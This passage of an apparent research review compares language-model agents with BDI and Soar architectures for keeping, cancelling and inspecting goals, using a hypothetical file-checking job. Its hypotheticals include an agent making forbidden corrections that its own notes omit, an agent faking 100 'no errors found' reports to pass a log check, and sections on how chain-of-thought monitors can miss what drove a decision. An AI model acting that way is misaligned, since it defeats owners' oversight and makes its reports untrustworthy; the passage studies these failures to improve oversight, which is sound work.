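The documents that each run found explain much of this. Runs that had found the same documents had similar internal states and went on to behave similarly. Once Mehta and Datta took the full text of the documents into account, the link between internal states and later behavior disappeared. The states also didn't distinguish questions the agent usually got right from those to which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

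They also told the agent to commit to a strategy. This reduced the variation in length by 28% compared with filler text of the same length, but didn't make the answers more accurate. The study shows that agents can settle early on an interpretation, whether it is right or wrong. It compares separate runs and doesn't follow one agent as it meets evidence against its first interpretation, so it doesn't show whether an agent would refuse to change its mind.

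*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examines when a model settles on an action within a single decision. The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning at various points and measured which action it would choose if made to answer immediately. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 752 of the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice at an identifiable point, the preference had already settled, typically about 523 tokens earlier.

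In a typical decision, then, the second half of the reasoning didn't change the action. This may be fine, because a model that has chosen well has no reason to switch. But if later reasoning turns up a good objection, such as a ban on corrections, it may come after the preference has settled.

Even an agent that notices its mistake has to find out what else depended on it. *DeepRewind* (2026) studies agents that research a topic and write reports, and finds that existing reflection methods don't track which claims, plans and parts of a draft depend on an early commitment. Truth-maintenance systems from the 1970s recorded the reasons for each belief and withdrew assumptions that led to a contradiction. Soar similarly deletes a substate when a fact it depends on changes. *DeepRewind* applies this idea to language agents with a graph of dependencies, so that the agent can undo only the work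 that a failed commitment affects.

Some agents in the trading experiments also held on to a temporary goal for too long. An agent that keeps buying fast-growing stocks after the fund has reached $5 billion drifts from its final goal because it sticks to its temporary one. A drift score measures the departure from the final goal but doesn't show that persistence caused it. Someone who sees only the score might try to make the agent more persistent, when it needs to be better at noticing that a phase has ended.

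The test with replaced instructions is closer to the case of a goal that no longer serves a purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept maximizing profits for a fund whose new goal was low emissions. With thinking, in one run it identified its holdings as the opposite of what its instructions required and decided to sell them all at once. But the researchers had changed the prompt without telling the model, so its earlier purchases looked like a long series of mistakes. An owner who cancels a job normally sends a message, which should be easier to notice.

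In both trading tests, a new goal also replaces the old one, whereas the hundred-file agent has nothing else to do after file 60 and only has to stop. The cancelled promises in Wei and colleagues' workplace chat are closer to its situation, though carrying out a promise there took one action rather than a long run of similar steps.

### Comparing language agents with BDI and Soar

None of these studies gave a BDI program or a Soar agent the same task as a language agent. The Tileworld experiments varied how often a BDI agent reconsidered its next target on a grid, so their scores can't be compared with the results of a trading simulation. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) does compare versions of one language agent. In a single game, removing a store of commitments managed by code made the agent abandon its plan at essentially every step.

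We would not learn much from running a BDI program on the trading task either. If its only plans were for buying clean stocks and selling polluting ones, it would score zero for drift because it would ignore every email from the pension fund, but it would also ignore a genuine order from management to change strategy.

A fair test would have to reward an agent both for holding its goal under pressure and for giving it up when the right person says so. The task with the hundred files could be such a test if the researchers added a few emails hinting that corrections would be welcome. They could then count separately the files each agent skipped, corrected against instructions, and checked after the cancellation.

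## Language models inside explicit goal machinery

Several research groups have put a language model inside a BDI program or a Soar agent to try to combine the explicit goals of those systems with the model's ability to understand an unexpected email.

These hybrids share a basic design. The model proposes a goal, a plan or a reading of the situation, and ordinary code decides whether the proposal changes what the agent has stored. Fan and Lan describe this as a cycle, which in simplified form is:

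```
proposal  :=  model(context, current intention)
action    :=  governor(stored state, proposal)
new state :=  update(stored state, action, observed result)
```

The governor is the code that has authority over the stored goals. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) divides the governor's work into three parts. An adoption filter decides when a proposed goal becomes an intention, for example after a person has approved it. A monitor checks whether the situation still supports the intention, and a reconsideration policy sets how often the agent replans and what triggers replanning.

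If a colleague writes to the agent with the hundred files, "It would be great if the typos were gone too," the model may propose correcting them as a new goal. The adoption filter can reject that goal if the programmer has written the owner's ban in a form that code can test, such as a list of permitted actions that doesn't include saving a file. Fan and Lan observe that current agent software often leaves the governor's decision to another model call, in which case the ban would again depend on a model's judgement.

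### When a model writes the missing plans

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let a language model add plans to a BDI agent's library while the agent runs. They built their prototype in JaKtA, a BDI language based on AgentSpeak.

When the agent has no applicable plan for an event, it sends the model a prompt containing the goal, the agent's beliefs, and the actions and goals it knows. The model writes one or more plans, code parses them, and the agent adds them to its library and continues. The plans may introduce new goals and beliefs but may use only actions the programmer has supplied. A model can take several seconds to answer, so Ciatto and colleagues recommend pausing only the intention that needs the plan. The agent with the hundred files could then answer an urgent message while it waited for the plan.

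In their example, an agent has to reach its home on a grid but can see only the neighbouring squares. A good set of plans would be:

```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, here)   <- true.
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)    <- move(Dir).
+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)  <- ?random_free_dir(Dir);

move(Dir); !reach(Obj).
```

If the agent is already home, it does nothing. If it sees its home in some direction, it moves there. Otherwise, it takes a step in a random free direction and tries again. The agent has no plan for choosing a random free direction, so this third plan would lead it to ask the model for another plan.

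Names like `reach` are arbitrary symbols to the interpreter, but the model relies on their meaning. Ciatto and colleagues so extended JaKtA to let programmers describe each goal, belief and action in ordinary language. A goal's description, which used to be a comment for other programmers, now affects what the agent does.

They tested four models, with five runs each:

| Model | Runs that reached home | Plans per run | Misused goals per run | Misused beliefs per run |
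|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7, with thinking | 60% | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

A goal or belief counts as misused if the model used it in a way that didn't fit the programmer's description. GPT-4.1 did this about once per run and still always succeeded, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did it and reached home only once. With five runs per model, the gap between 60% and 40% is a single run, so the ranking is uncertain. The goal also stayed fixed, since the programmer had written it and nobody cancelled it.

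A cancellation could cause trouble in this design. In the AgentSpeak file job, the context `not cancelled` stops the agent by leaving `!check(61)` without an applicable plan. But in the design of Ciatto and colleagues, an agent with no applicable plan asks the model for a new one. The model might write a plan for checking files that applies even after a cancellation, and the job would continue. Or, because `cancelled` is among the agent's beliefs, the model might write a plan that does nothing. The agent would then run through the last 40 numbers and count the whole job as achieved.

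The same feature could also help if the programmer had written no plan that mentions `cancelled`. An agent that asks for a plan whenever an event lacks one could get a plan that drops the job, if it is allowed to drop intentions. Ciatto and colleagues tested neither case.

### A BDI loop around a model

A model can also match plans to situations. Bădică and colleagues describe NatBDI, whose plans and beliefs are sentences. To check whether a plan's context fits the agent's beliefs, NatBDI uses a model trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another. A context such as "the owner still wants the files checked" could then match a belief worded quite differently. But the model can make mistakes in this context test, which in AgentSpeak either matches or doesn't.

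People still write NatBDI's plans. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, gave the model almost every job in the loop and used code mainly to check its output. One of their test questions asks how many thousand hours the runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at his record marathon pace. The model first turns the question into an intention, which in shortened form is:

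```
type:        compute a ratio, with retrieval and rounding
goal:        calculate the time required
satisfied:   ground_belief(final_answer) is known
still open:  distance, pace, rounded result
```

A ground belief is a named value in the agent's store. The model then picks a plan from the library or writes a new one, with a condition for each step. When a step ends, the code checks its condition without relying on the model's report of success. About 90% of the conditions require that some belief "is known", so the code only looks for its name in the store. The model tests other conditions by writing a small logic program or, as a last resort, judges them itself. If a step fails its check, the agent plans again with what it has learned, up to a fixed number of cycles.

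The check for a known belief uses no model call, so the model can't override it. However, it tests only whether a value exists, not whether it is correct. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and eventually answered about 0.00036, when the correct answer was 17. In the file job, the condition "`files_checked` is known" would be true as soon as the store contained the value 36. The check also misses a correct number if a step saves it under an unexpected name, and the steps that need that number may never start.

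The model can also end the job without meeting the condition. According to Lawton and colleagues, if any step's output contains the words "FINAL ANSWER" and a value, the program takes that value and leaves the loop.

They ran the agent on a small model, Qwen3-8B, and tested it on 53 of the easier questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching, reading files and calculating. It answered five correctly (9.4%) in a single pass, whether it started with no plans or with 52 from an earlier run. With three rounds, and feedback on wrong answers between them, it got seven right (13.2%). People score about 95%. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame poor web searches and the agent's habit of searching the web for information that was in a file it had been given. They didn't run the same model in a plain loop, so the results don't show whether the BDI structure improved or worsened its performance.

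### Rules and knowledge for Soar

Soar's rules take time and expertise to write. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them from a problem description in English. Soar then runs the rules, and a second model call, the critic, reads the record of the run and suggests improvements. The language model revises the rules, and the best versions go into a store of examples for later attempts.

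Yuan and colleagues tested this on 100 water-jug problems like the one in the Soar tutorial. The shortest solutions took eight decisions on average.

| Method | Problems solved | Average decisions when solved |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 84% | 27,019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen-Max, no example | 0% | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20,344 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 20,670 |
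| Gemini 2.5 Flash, full method | 86% | 14 |
| Qwen-Max, full method | 91% | 16 |

Removing the critic reduced the success rate by 23%, so the models gained a lot from feedback on how their rules had performed. The comparison with handwritten rules overstates the method's advantage, because those rules were deliberately basic and the full method received them as its first example. The handwritten rules already solved 84% of the problems, so the method mainly improved on them by finding much shorter solutions. An experienced Soar programmer could presumably have written faster rules too.

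Once the rules are in place, Soar creates and deletes subgoals as usual, and no later email can change them unless a rule allows it. But a Soar goal may exist only in a rule, so a model that writes the rules may also define the goal. In a jug problem, anyone can check whether the right jug contains one litre. But if a model wrote a rule that ended the file job when no file was open, the agent might stop after closing the first file, and the owner would have to read the rule to find out why.

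James Kirk, Robert Wray, John Laird and their colleagues have explored another arrangement, in which a Soar agent consults a language model for knowledge it needs to learn new tasks. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (2025) illustrates this with a request to ChatGPT for a scrambled-egg recipe in a few simple steps. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a robot design in which the model also translates people's words into symbols the agent can use. Soar controls the robot and checks the model's answers against its knowledge of the current situation.

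Such an agent could reject a recipe step that needs a whisk if it knows the kitchen has none, but it would have no grounds to reject a wrong cooking time if it knew nothing about eggs. By the time of the paper, the robot project had done little to connect a model to this particular agent, so the checking is so far mostly a plan.

### Taking the stored plan away

None of these studies measures how much an agent benefits from having code hold its commitments. Arjmandi tried to measure this by removing the commitments. His agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. One model call interprets what has changed on the screen, another proposes goals and experiments, and a third chooses actions. A program called the Executive controls everything the agent stores. It accepts a rule about the game as tested only if the agent recorded a prediction before acting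 and the prediction came true.

The Executive also turns accepted goals into a plan, which the acting model uses. Arjmandi switched this plan off and left the rest of the system unchanged. In every run, the code computed the plan the full system would have adopted, so that both versions could be scored against it. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the action in that plan nor hit its target.

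He ran each version three times on one game. The abandonment score was 0.00 with the plan switched on. Without the plan, it was 1.00 in two runs and undefined in the third, where the agent never produced what the code needed to build a reference plan.

The agent without the store never saw the plan, because the code compiled it in the background and kept it out of the model's input. The change from 0.00 to 1.00 may therefore show only that the agent failed to follow a plan it didn't know about, rather than that it gives up its plan as soon as code stops holding it.

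The agent still had its goals, because a separate mechanism, which was left on in these runs, put every active goal into the prompt at each turn. It may have been pursuing the same goals in a different way. The large number of comparisons, up to 394 in one run, doesn't settle the question, because if the agent never took the first step of the hidden plan, that one step may have been counted against it many times.

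The experiment does show that the agent followed a plan reliably when code supplied one. To test whether it would also have kept a plan itself, Arjmandi would need a version that showed the model the plan as text and let it choose whether to follow it. Comparing that version with the full system would isolate the effect of code holding the plan. Fan and Lan recommend testing any such mechanism in a similar way, by keeping the record but removing its control over the agent.

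Following the plan didn't help the agent win. In 52 runs, no version completed a level, and neither did the simpler agents Arjmandi used for comparison. He reports this prominently and doesn't claim that the system plays well. A fundraising page, Manifund's *assay agents that cannot act off the record*, describes another program from his GitHub account that also requires a prediction before every action. The page claims success in 24 of 25 games, but this is the project's own figure, and a total score can't show how much a stored commitment contributed.

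*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) found a much smaller effect using a different measure. It tests an assistant that stores intentions and acts on them when the right moment comes. Making the assistant discard its pending intentions at each new event lowered its F1 score, which reflects both missed and unnecessary actions, by only about two points with either of two Claude models. The effect is probably smaller because this score measures whether the assistant did the right things, whereas Arjmandi's score measures agreement with a particular plan. An agent can often work out a useful action again without the stored intention.

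Removing finished intentions mattered too. When the researchers disabled this, the assistant raised more false alarms, because old intentions went on triggering actions.

### An intention record for the file job

Fan and Lan propose a record that would hold a commitment and the terms for ending it in one place. For the hundred files, it could look like this while the agent is on file 37:

| Field | Entry |
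|---|---|
| Goal | Every file from 1 to 100 has an inspection report, and no file has changed |
| Rationale | The owner asked for a list of errors |
| Plan | Open, inspect and close each file in order; next, inspect file 37 |
| Continuation condition | The owner still wants the list, and some files have no report |
| Reconsideration triggers | A message from the owner, an urgent message from anyone, a file that won't open |
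| Authority | Only the owner may cancel the job or lift the ban on changes; the agent may choose its method |
| Termination status | Not ended |

When the urgent message arrives at file 37, the governor suspends the job, and the plan field records where the agent stopped. After file 60, the owner's email triggers reconsideration, and the model proposes treating it as a cancellation. The governor checks the sender against the authority field and ends the job, which it would not have done if a colleague had sent the same email.

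Separating authority over the goal from authority over the method helps prevent an agent from replacing a hard goal with an easier one, a problem that a plain task list doesn't address. If file 80 won't open, the agent may try another program, but it can't quietly change the goal to "check the files that open easily".

Fan and Lan haven't built or tested this record. They list ways it could fail, including commitments that outlive their purpose, constant switching between methods, and stopping too early. They say a test should compare an agent that has the record with a simpler one, giving both the same model, prompt, tools and budget. The record would be unnecessary if the simpler agent did as well without using more resources.

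### What the model still controls

Code can keep a goal's wording unchanged, but the model's interpretation of it can still vary. The record above requires an "inspection report" on every file. The model might check every figure in file 5 but only look quickly for spelling mistakes in file 90. Comparing the stored goals would show no drift, because the wording would be identical. A programmer can leave less room for interpretation by listing what each report must contain, but a person or model still has to judge whether the figures are right.

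The language model also supplies many of the beliefs that cause the code to drop a goal. If the owner writes, "We may not need all of these after all," the model must decide whether that is a cancellation. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when the agent misinterprets language, lacks information or uses a tool that has unexpected effects. A rule that the agent always stops after a cancellation guarantees very little if the agent can record a cancellation that never happened.

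Letting such a belief end an intention can make a mistake harder to undo. A ReAct agent that misreads the owner's email may read it correctly on the next step, because the email is still in its context. If a BDI program receives the false belief `cancelled` and drops the intention, it loses its record of how far the job had got, and nothing prompts it to check the email again. The programmer could reduce the damage by saving dropped jobs along with their progress, or by having the agent ask the owner to confirm before it discards the work.

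Success tests have a similar weakness. Arjmandi's Executive ignores a model's claim to have finished and checks its log for the required events. He acknowledges that a model can still game a goal defined by the number of records, and that a wrong theory can pass if the agent's experiments wouldn't have exposed it. In the file job, the log might show that the agent opened all 100 files, wrote 100 reports and changed nothing, even if it just wrote "no errors found" 100 times without checking the files.

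## What an observer can read from each kind of agent

If an agent writes "no errors found" 100 times without reading the files, its log accurately records what it wrote and anyone can follow it, but the owner can't tell from the log whether the agent checked anything.

An observer can judge a record of what an agent is doing by three standards, and a record that meets one may fail another. The record is readable if the observer can understand it. It drives the agent's behaviour if changing it would change what the agent does. It is complete if it includes everything important to the agent's next steps.

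A record of every step of a computation would be too long to use, so completeness needs a limit. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes counting a language model's written reasoning as complete if it states the key factors that influenced the answer, even if it omits most of the computation. The same standard suits a stack of intentions or a to-do list.

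A comment in a Soar program may describe the job in clear English, but Soar ignores comments. A number in one of the program's rules may determine when the job ends, but the owner would probably never find it. A to-do list may name the right task and affect what the agent does, but leave out the ban on corrections.

### BDI and Soar agents at file 50

Suppose the owner asks at file 50 whether the agent is still going to finish. In the AgentSpeak version, a programmer could look inside the agent and find this:

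```
beliefs
   urgent(m1)

intentions
   check(50)     still to do: inspect(50); close(50)
   check_files   still to do: files 51 to 100
```

The programmer can trace why each entry is on the stack. Someone gave the agent the goal `check_files` at the start, and the loop in `check_files` posted `check(50)`. The interpreter takes the agent's next step from this stack, so the stack drives the agent's behaviour.

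The belief `urgent(m1)` is easier to misread. The agent answered that message while working on file 37, but no plan removed the belief afterwards. The only sign that the agent has dealt with the message is that the agent no longer has an intention for it.

The stack also doesn't show what would end the job early. To predict how the agent will respond to a cancellation, the programmer has to search the plan library for a plan that mentions `cancelled`.

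A Soar agent that keeps its place on the top state might look like this:

```
top state S1
   job-wanted    yes
   next-file     50
   operator      check-files

substate S2
   superstate    S1
   impasse       no-change
   file-open     yes
   operator      inspect-file
```

According to the Soar manual, the architecture itself writes the entries for the links between states, the type of impasse and the selected operator, and no rule can directly change them. The programmer can therefore trust them to show which subgoals Soar is working on. But rules wrote `next-file`, and a faulty rule could have written the wrong number.

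The programmer can also work out from the rules what each entry depends on, such as whether `check-files` will disappear if `job-wanted` changes.

All this depends on the names meaning what they appear to mean. According to the manual, Soar would run the blocks-world program the same way if the programmer had called the blocks "chandeliers". Labels such as S1 are only pointers and may differ between runs. An owner who reads `job-wanted yes` has to trust that the rules test that entry. If the goal exists only in a rule, working memory won't show it.

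### Asking a BDI agent why

Most owners would rather ask an agent a question than read its belief base. BDI agents are well suited to answering because their programs represent beliefs and goals separately. According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), a log typically stores the agent's past beliefs, goals and actions, and an algorithm selects those that explain a particular action.

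Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The agent fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. Asked why it fetched the card, it gives six reasons:

| Type | Reasons |
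|---|---|
| Desire | It wanted kitchen coffee |
| Beliefs | It had its own card; a staff card was available; Ann wasn't in her office |
| Preferences | It preferred its own card to a colleague's; it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee |

The algorithm finds these by working through a tree of the agent's goals and plans. It collects the goals above the action, the conditions that made the action possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the available options the agent didn't take.

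People often want a narrower answer. If someone asks why the agent fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the algorithm leaves out everything the two options have in common. The remaining reasons are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees. As full answers grew beyond ten reasons, the typical contrastive answer stayed about the same length.

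The preferences are the weakest part of these answers. If an agent chose one available option over another, the basic algorithm reports that it preferred the one it chose. But the interpreter may have taken the first applicable plan on its list, in which case the reported preference would only reflect the order of the plans.

If someone asked the agent in the file job why it opened file 50, it could reply that it wanted to check all the files. If its plan has the context `not cancelled`, it could add that it believed the job hadn't been cancelled. It couldn't mention that the owner needs the list of errors by Friday unless a programmer had put this into the program.

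Explanations don't always reassure people. Winikoff analysed survey answers from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither type produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

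The study measured trust, confidence and how well people thought they understood the system. It didn't test whether they could predict what the robot would do next, which is what the owner of the hundred files wants to know.

### Checking every possible run

An explanation covers one action in one run. A model checker is a program that explores every possible run of another program to test whether a stated property always holds. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) applied this method to agents written in GWENDOLEN, a BDI language.

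Their checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program and looks directly at its beliefs, goals and intentions. It counts an agent as intending something if that thing is among the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan that can achieve it. In one example, a robot lifts rubble off people after an earthquake, and the checker confirmed this property:

```
B human(X,Y)  →  ◇ ( I free(human)  ∨  B free(human) )
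```

Here B means "believes", I means "intends" and ◇ means "eventually". If the robot believes there is a person at position (X,Y), it will eventually either intend to free that person or believe that the person is free.

The checker can't run the real world, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the robot's sensors with random input, and the checker tried every combination of inputs they had allowed. This shows what the agent will decide given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The researchers consider it most important to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe.

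Proving something about the world itself requires added assumptions. A second robot searches for survivors on a three-by-three grid. The proof that it will eventually find the trapped person assumes that its sensors and motors work and that the person doesn't move. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the person might always be in a different square from the robot. Stating the assumptions lets a reader judge whether they are realistic.

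The largest case they report is a satellite that must take up a position in a formation. It has three thrusters, any of which may break. The checker confirmed that if the satellite can get a plan for reaching its position, it will eventually believe either that it is holding that position or that a thruster is broken. The check covered 16,609 states and took 1 hour 19 minutes on a laptop. A similar check without thruster failures covered 33 states and took ten seconds.

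Model checking also found errors that the team had missed when testing the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" that caused faults, and on physical test equipment. The errors involved information that changed very quickly, such as when a thruster broke again just after the agent had fixed it. The programmers added plans to handle these cases.

The number of cases quickly becomes too large to check. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) checked an agent for vehicles that drive in a close convoy. They confirmed, for example, that a vehicle never starts changing lanes to join unless it believes the convoy's leader has agreed. Checking one vehicle's agent took around 12 hours. When they added two procedures for dealing with communication delays, AJPF could no longer verify any property.

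Kamali and colleagues studied several vehicles together using a simpler, hand-built model that left out the agents' beliefs and intentions. A different checker verified the model's properties in less than three seconds. The model also covered timing, which AJPF can't handle, but it was not the program that runs in the vehicles.

The behavior of a large set of rules is also hard for people to predict. In the AgentSpeak file job, adding a failure plan undid the programmer's protection against checking cancelled files, although each line looked reasonable. A model checker can find such interactions if the program is small enough. In a larger program, people may miss them even if they can read every rule.

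### What a proof about beliefs leaves out

In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis put a small BDI agent on a robot that inspects nuclear sites. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and the agent's only job is to stop it when an obstacle comes within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, shown here with the property that the researchers verified:

```
+too_close : true  <-  stop_moving, +stopped

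□ ( B too_close  →  ◇ B stopped )
```

Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. This property would hold even if the brakes had failed, because the plan adds the belief `stopped` right after sending the command to stop, without checking the wheels.

The safety requirement is also stricter than the verified property, because it requires the robot to stop *immediately* rather than "eventually". The proof does not cover the code that turns laser readings into the belief `too_close`. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They separately verified a model of the software that blocks movement commands, and the real robot stopped every time in their laboratory tests. The case for trusting the robot therefore rests on both the proofs and the tests.

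The word "eventually" would cause a similar problem in the file job. A programmer might verify that once an agent believes `cancelled`, it eventually has no intention to check files. The faulty program that ignores cancellations would pass, because it has no such intention after it finishes all 100 files.

It would be better to check that the agent never opens another file once it believes the job is cancelled. A model checker could then find a case that a person might miss, in which the agent chooses its plan for file 61 but takes a step on another intention before opening the file. If the cancellation arrives then, the agent has already checked that the context `not cancelled` holds, so it opens file 61 anyway.

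The owner would still need someone to explain what the formula means. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating such properties into ordinary language, so that people without formal training can compare them with what they asked for.

### A language agent at file 50

The owner of a language agent may not need a translator. At file 50, the available records could look like this:

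```
instruction   Check all 100 files in order. Report errors, but don't
              correct them, because a colleague is rewriting the set.
notes         1 to 49 checked, 50 open. Urgent message answered at 37.
task list     49 completed, 1 in progress, 50 pending
reasoning     The total in this file looks wrong. I'll add up the
              figures before I report it.
tool log      opened 1 to 50; saved 12 and 31
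```

Anyone can understand most of this. The instruction even gives the reason for the ban on corrections, while the AgentSpeak program has no place for a reason unless a programmer adds one. If the colleague has since finished rewriting, the owner can see from the instruction that the ban is out of date, but someone looking at the goal `check_files` could not tell.

The only sign of trouble is in the tool log, which shows that the agent saved files 12 and 31. This suggests that it has already made forbidden corrections. The model wrote the notes, task list and reasoning, and none of them mentions this. The scaffold recorded each action in the log as it ran, so the log doesn't depend on the model's honesty or memory. In this way it is much like the entries that Soar writes for itself.

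The AgentSpeak interpreter can't overlook an intention, but a language model may give the ban on corrections a lot of weight at file 11 and very little at file 12. The intention is therefore a better guide to what the program will do next, although the instruction explains the goal better.

The owner also needs to know which of these records the model received. A note on disk has no effect on a step if the scaffold didn't load it. Product descriptions may not make this clear. Fan and Lan point out that developers use the word "memory" for saved program states, event logs, searchable stores, text in the current context and libraries of skills. A reliable inspection would start with the exact context for that step.

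Dividing the agent into parts can give an observer more to read. Liu and colleagues argue that designs borrowed from cognitive science make language agents easier to interpret, though they don't claim to have measured this. One of their examples, the Modular Agentic Planner, has separate modules for breaking down a task, proposing actions, monitoring errors, predicting results, evaluating them and coordinating the work. An observer could see which module first let a forbidden correction through. But each module is a language model, so the observer would still have to work out why that happened.

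### Whether written reasoning reveals what mattered

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they act, and this seems to answer the owner's question of why they acted. Researchers test whether it does with a monitor, usually another language model, which reads the reasoning and tries to infer something about the first model's behaviour. Reasoning is monitorable to the extent that the monitor succeeds.

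*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests developed by Guan and colleagues (2025). The monitor reads the reasoning and some information about the task, but not the final answer. There are three types of test:

| Type | What the monitor looks for | How it could work in the file job |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | An outside influence that changed the response | Half the runs include a note praising corrections; does the reasoning show its influence? |
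| Process | Steps that the task requires | Does the reasoning show the agent adding up the figures? |
| Outcome property | A feature of the final response | Can the monitor tell that the agent is about to change the file? |

Intervention tests come closest to asking what drove an answer, because the researchers know what they changed. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from MonitorBench, a set of tests by Wang and colleagues (2026):

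```
score = min( F / R, 1 )
```

*F* is the share of successful runs with the intervention in which the monitor attributes the response to the intervention. *R* is the minimum share of those successes that the intervention must have caused.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40% of runs, and in 80% when the researchers add a hint. At least half of the correct answers with the hint must be due to the hint, so *R* is 0.5. If the monitor attributes 30% of those correct answers to the hint, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

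The score doesn't require every successful run to mention the hint, since the model would have answered some of them correctly anyway. But on its own, it also gives a perfect score to a monitor that always attributes the answer to the hint. For outcome tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* uses a stricter measure, the geometric mean of how often the monitor flags cases it should flag and how often it correctly leaves the others unflagged, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

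The MonitorBench average also includes only questions where the intervention improved the success rate. It excludes cases where a hint made the model do worse, which an owner would want to know about.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer, where one might expect the important steps to appear in the text. The paper describes itself as the first to demonstrate such failures. It uses a second score that requires the reasoning to be monitorable only when the model needs it, which separates these failures from cases where the model could have answered immediately and the text may contribute little.

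Such a failure could happen at file 50. The agent may need to write out a long sum to discover that a total is wrong. But its decision to correct the total may come from a sentence it read in file 12 and never mentions. Every line of the sum would be correct and relevant, but the written reasoning would leave out the factor that mattered most to the owner.

A single score for how easy a model is to monitor would also be misleading. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models to see whether those that more closely follow instructions about their written reasoning are easier or harder to monitor. The relationship varied with both the kind of instruction and the test.

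These tests require the full reasoning. It was available in the study of looped language models, which run text through the same layers several times, because all the models tested were open-source. The owner of a commercial agent may see less. For example, part of Codex's summaries is encrypted.

### Changing the record

Changing a record is a more direct way to find out whether it drives behaviour. The researcher copies the agent at file 50, edits or deletes only one record in the copy, and compares what the original and the copy do next. A language model's output varies between runs, so the researcher has to run each version many times.

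If the researcher deletes an AgentSpeak agent's intention to check files, the agent stops checking them. If the researcher renames the goal everywhere it appears in the program, the agent behaves exactly as before, because its behaviour depends on the structure and not on the English word.

In language agents, whether a written record guides behavior depends on the model and the record. Changing a written thought in *ReflAct* affected the model's next step, as did changing a count in Serval's experiment. But when Menon and colleagues replaced the instructions in an agent's system prompt, GPT-5.1 followed the new goal and Qwen3-235B kept to the old one, so an observer who relied on the new prompt would have been wrong about Qwen3-235B's goal.

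An incomplete record can also drive behaviour. In Wei and colleagues' workplace chat, a record that left out the cancellation made Gemma more likely to carry out a cancelled promise.

If deleting a record has no effect, that doesn't prove the record was useless. The owner's instruction and the task list both tell the agent to check 100 files, so either may be enough. A better experiment would make them disagree:

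| Instruction | Task list | Agent stops after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 files | 60 files | File 60 | The list decides |
| 100 files | 60 files | File 100 | The instruction decides |
| 60 files | 100 files | File 60 | The instruction decides |
| 60 files | 100 files | File 100 | The list decides |

The researcher needs to run both combinations, because an agent that stops at file 60 in each may be following whichever record lets it finish sooner. An agent may also notice the contradiction and ask the owner, which would be good behaviour but make the experiment harder to interpret. An edited record can also look like a mistake, so the agent may treat it differently from a normal one.

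Researchers can also look for a goal in the numbers a model computes internally as it reads its context. This could reveal an aim that the text omits, but researchers can easily mistake something else for a goal. For example, the internal similarity that Mehta and Datta measured might have been a sign of early commitment, but the documents each run had read explained its link to later behaviour.

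A pattern that appears whenever an agent is correcting files might reflect only that the files contain errors. To show that the pattern represents a goal, researchers would have to change it without changing the text and see whether the agent stopped making corrections.
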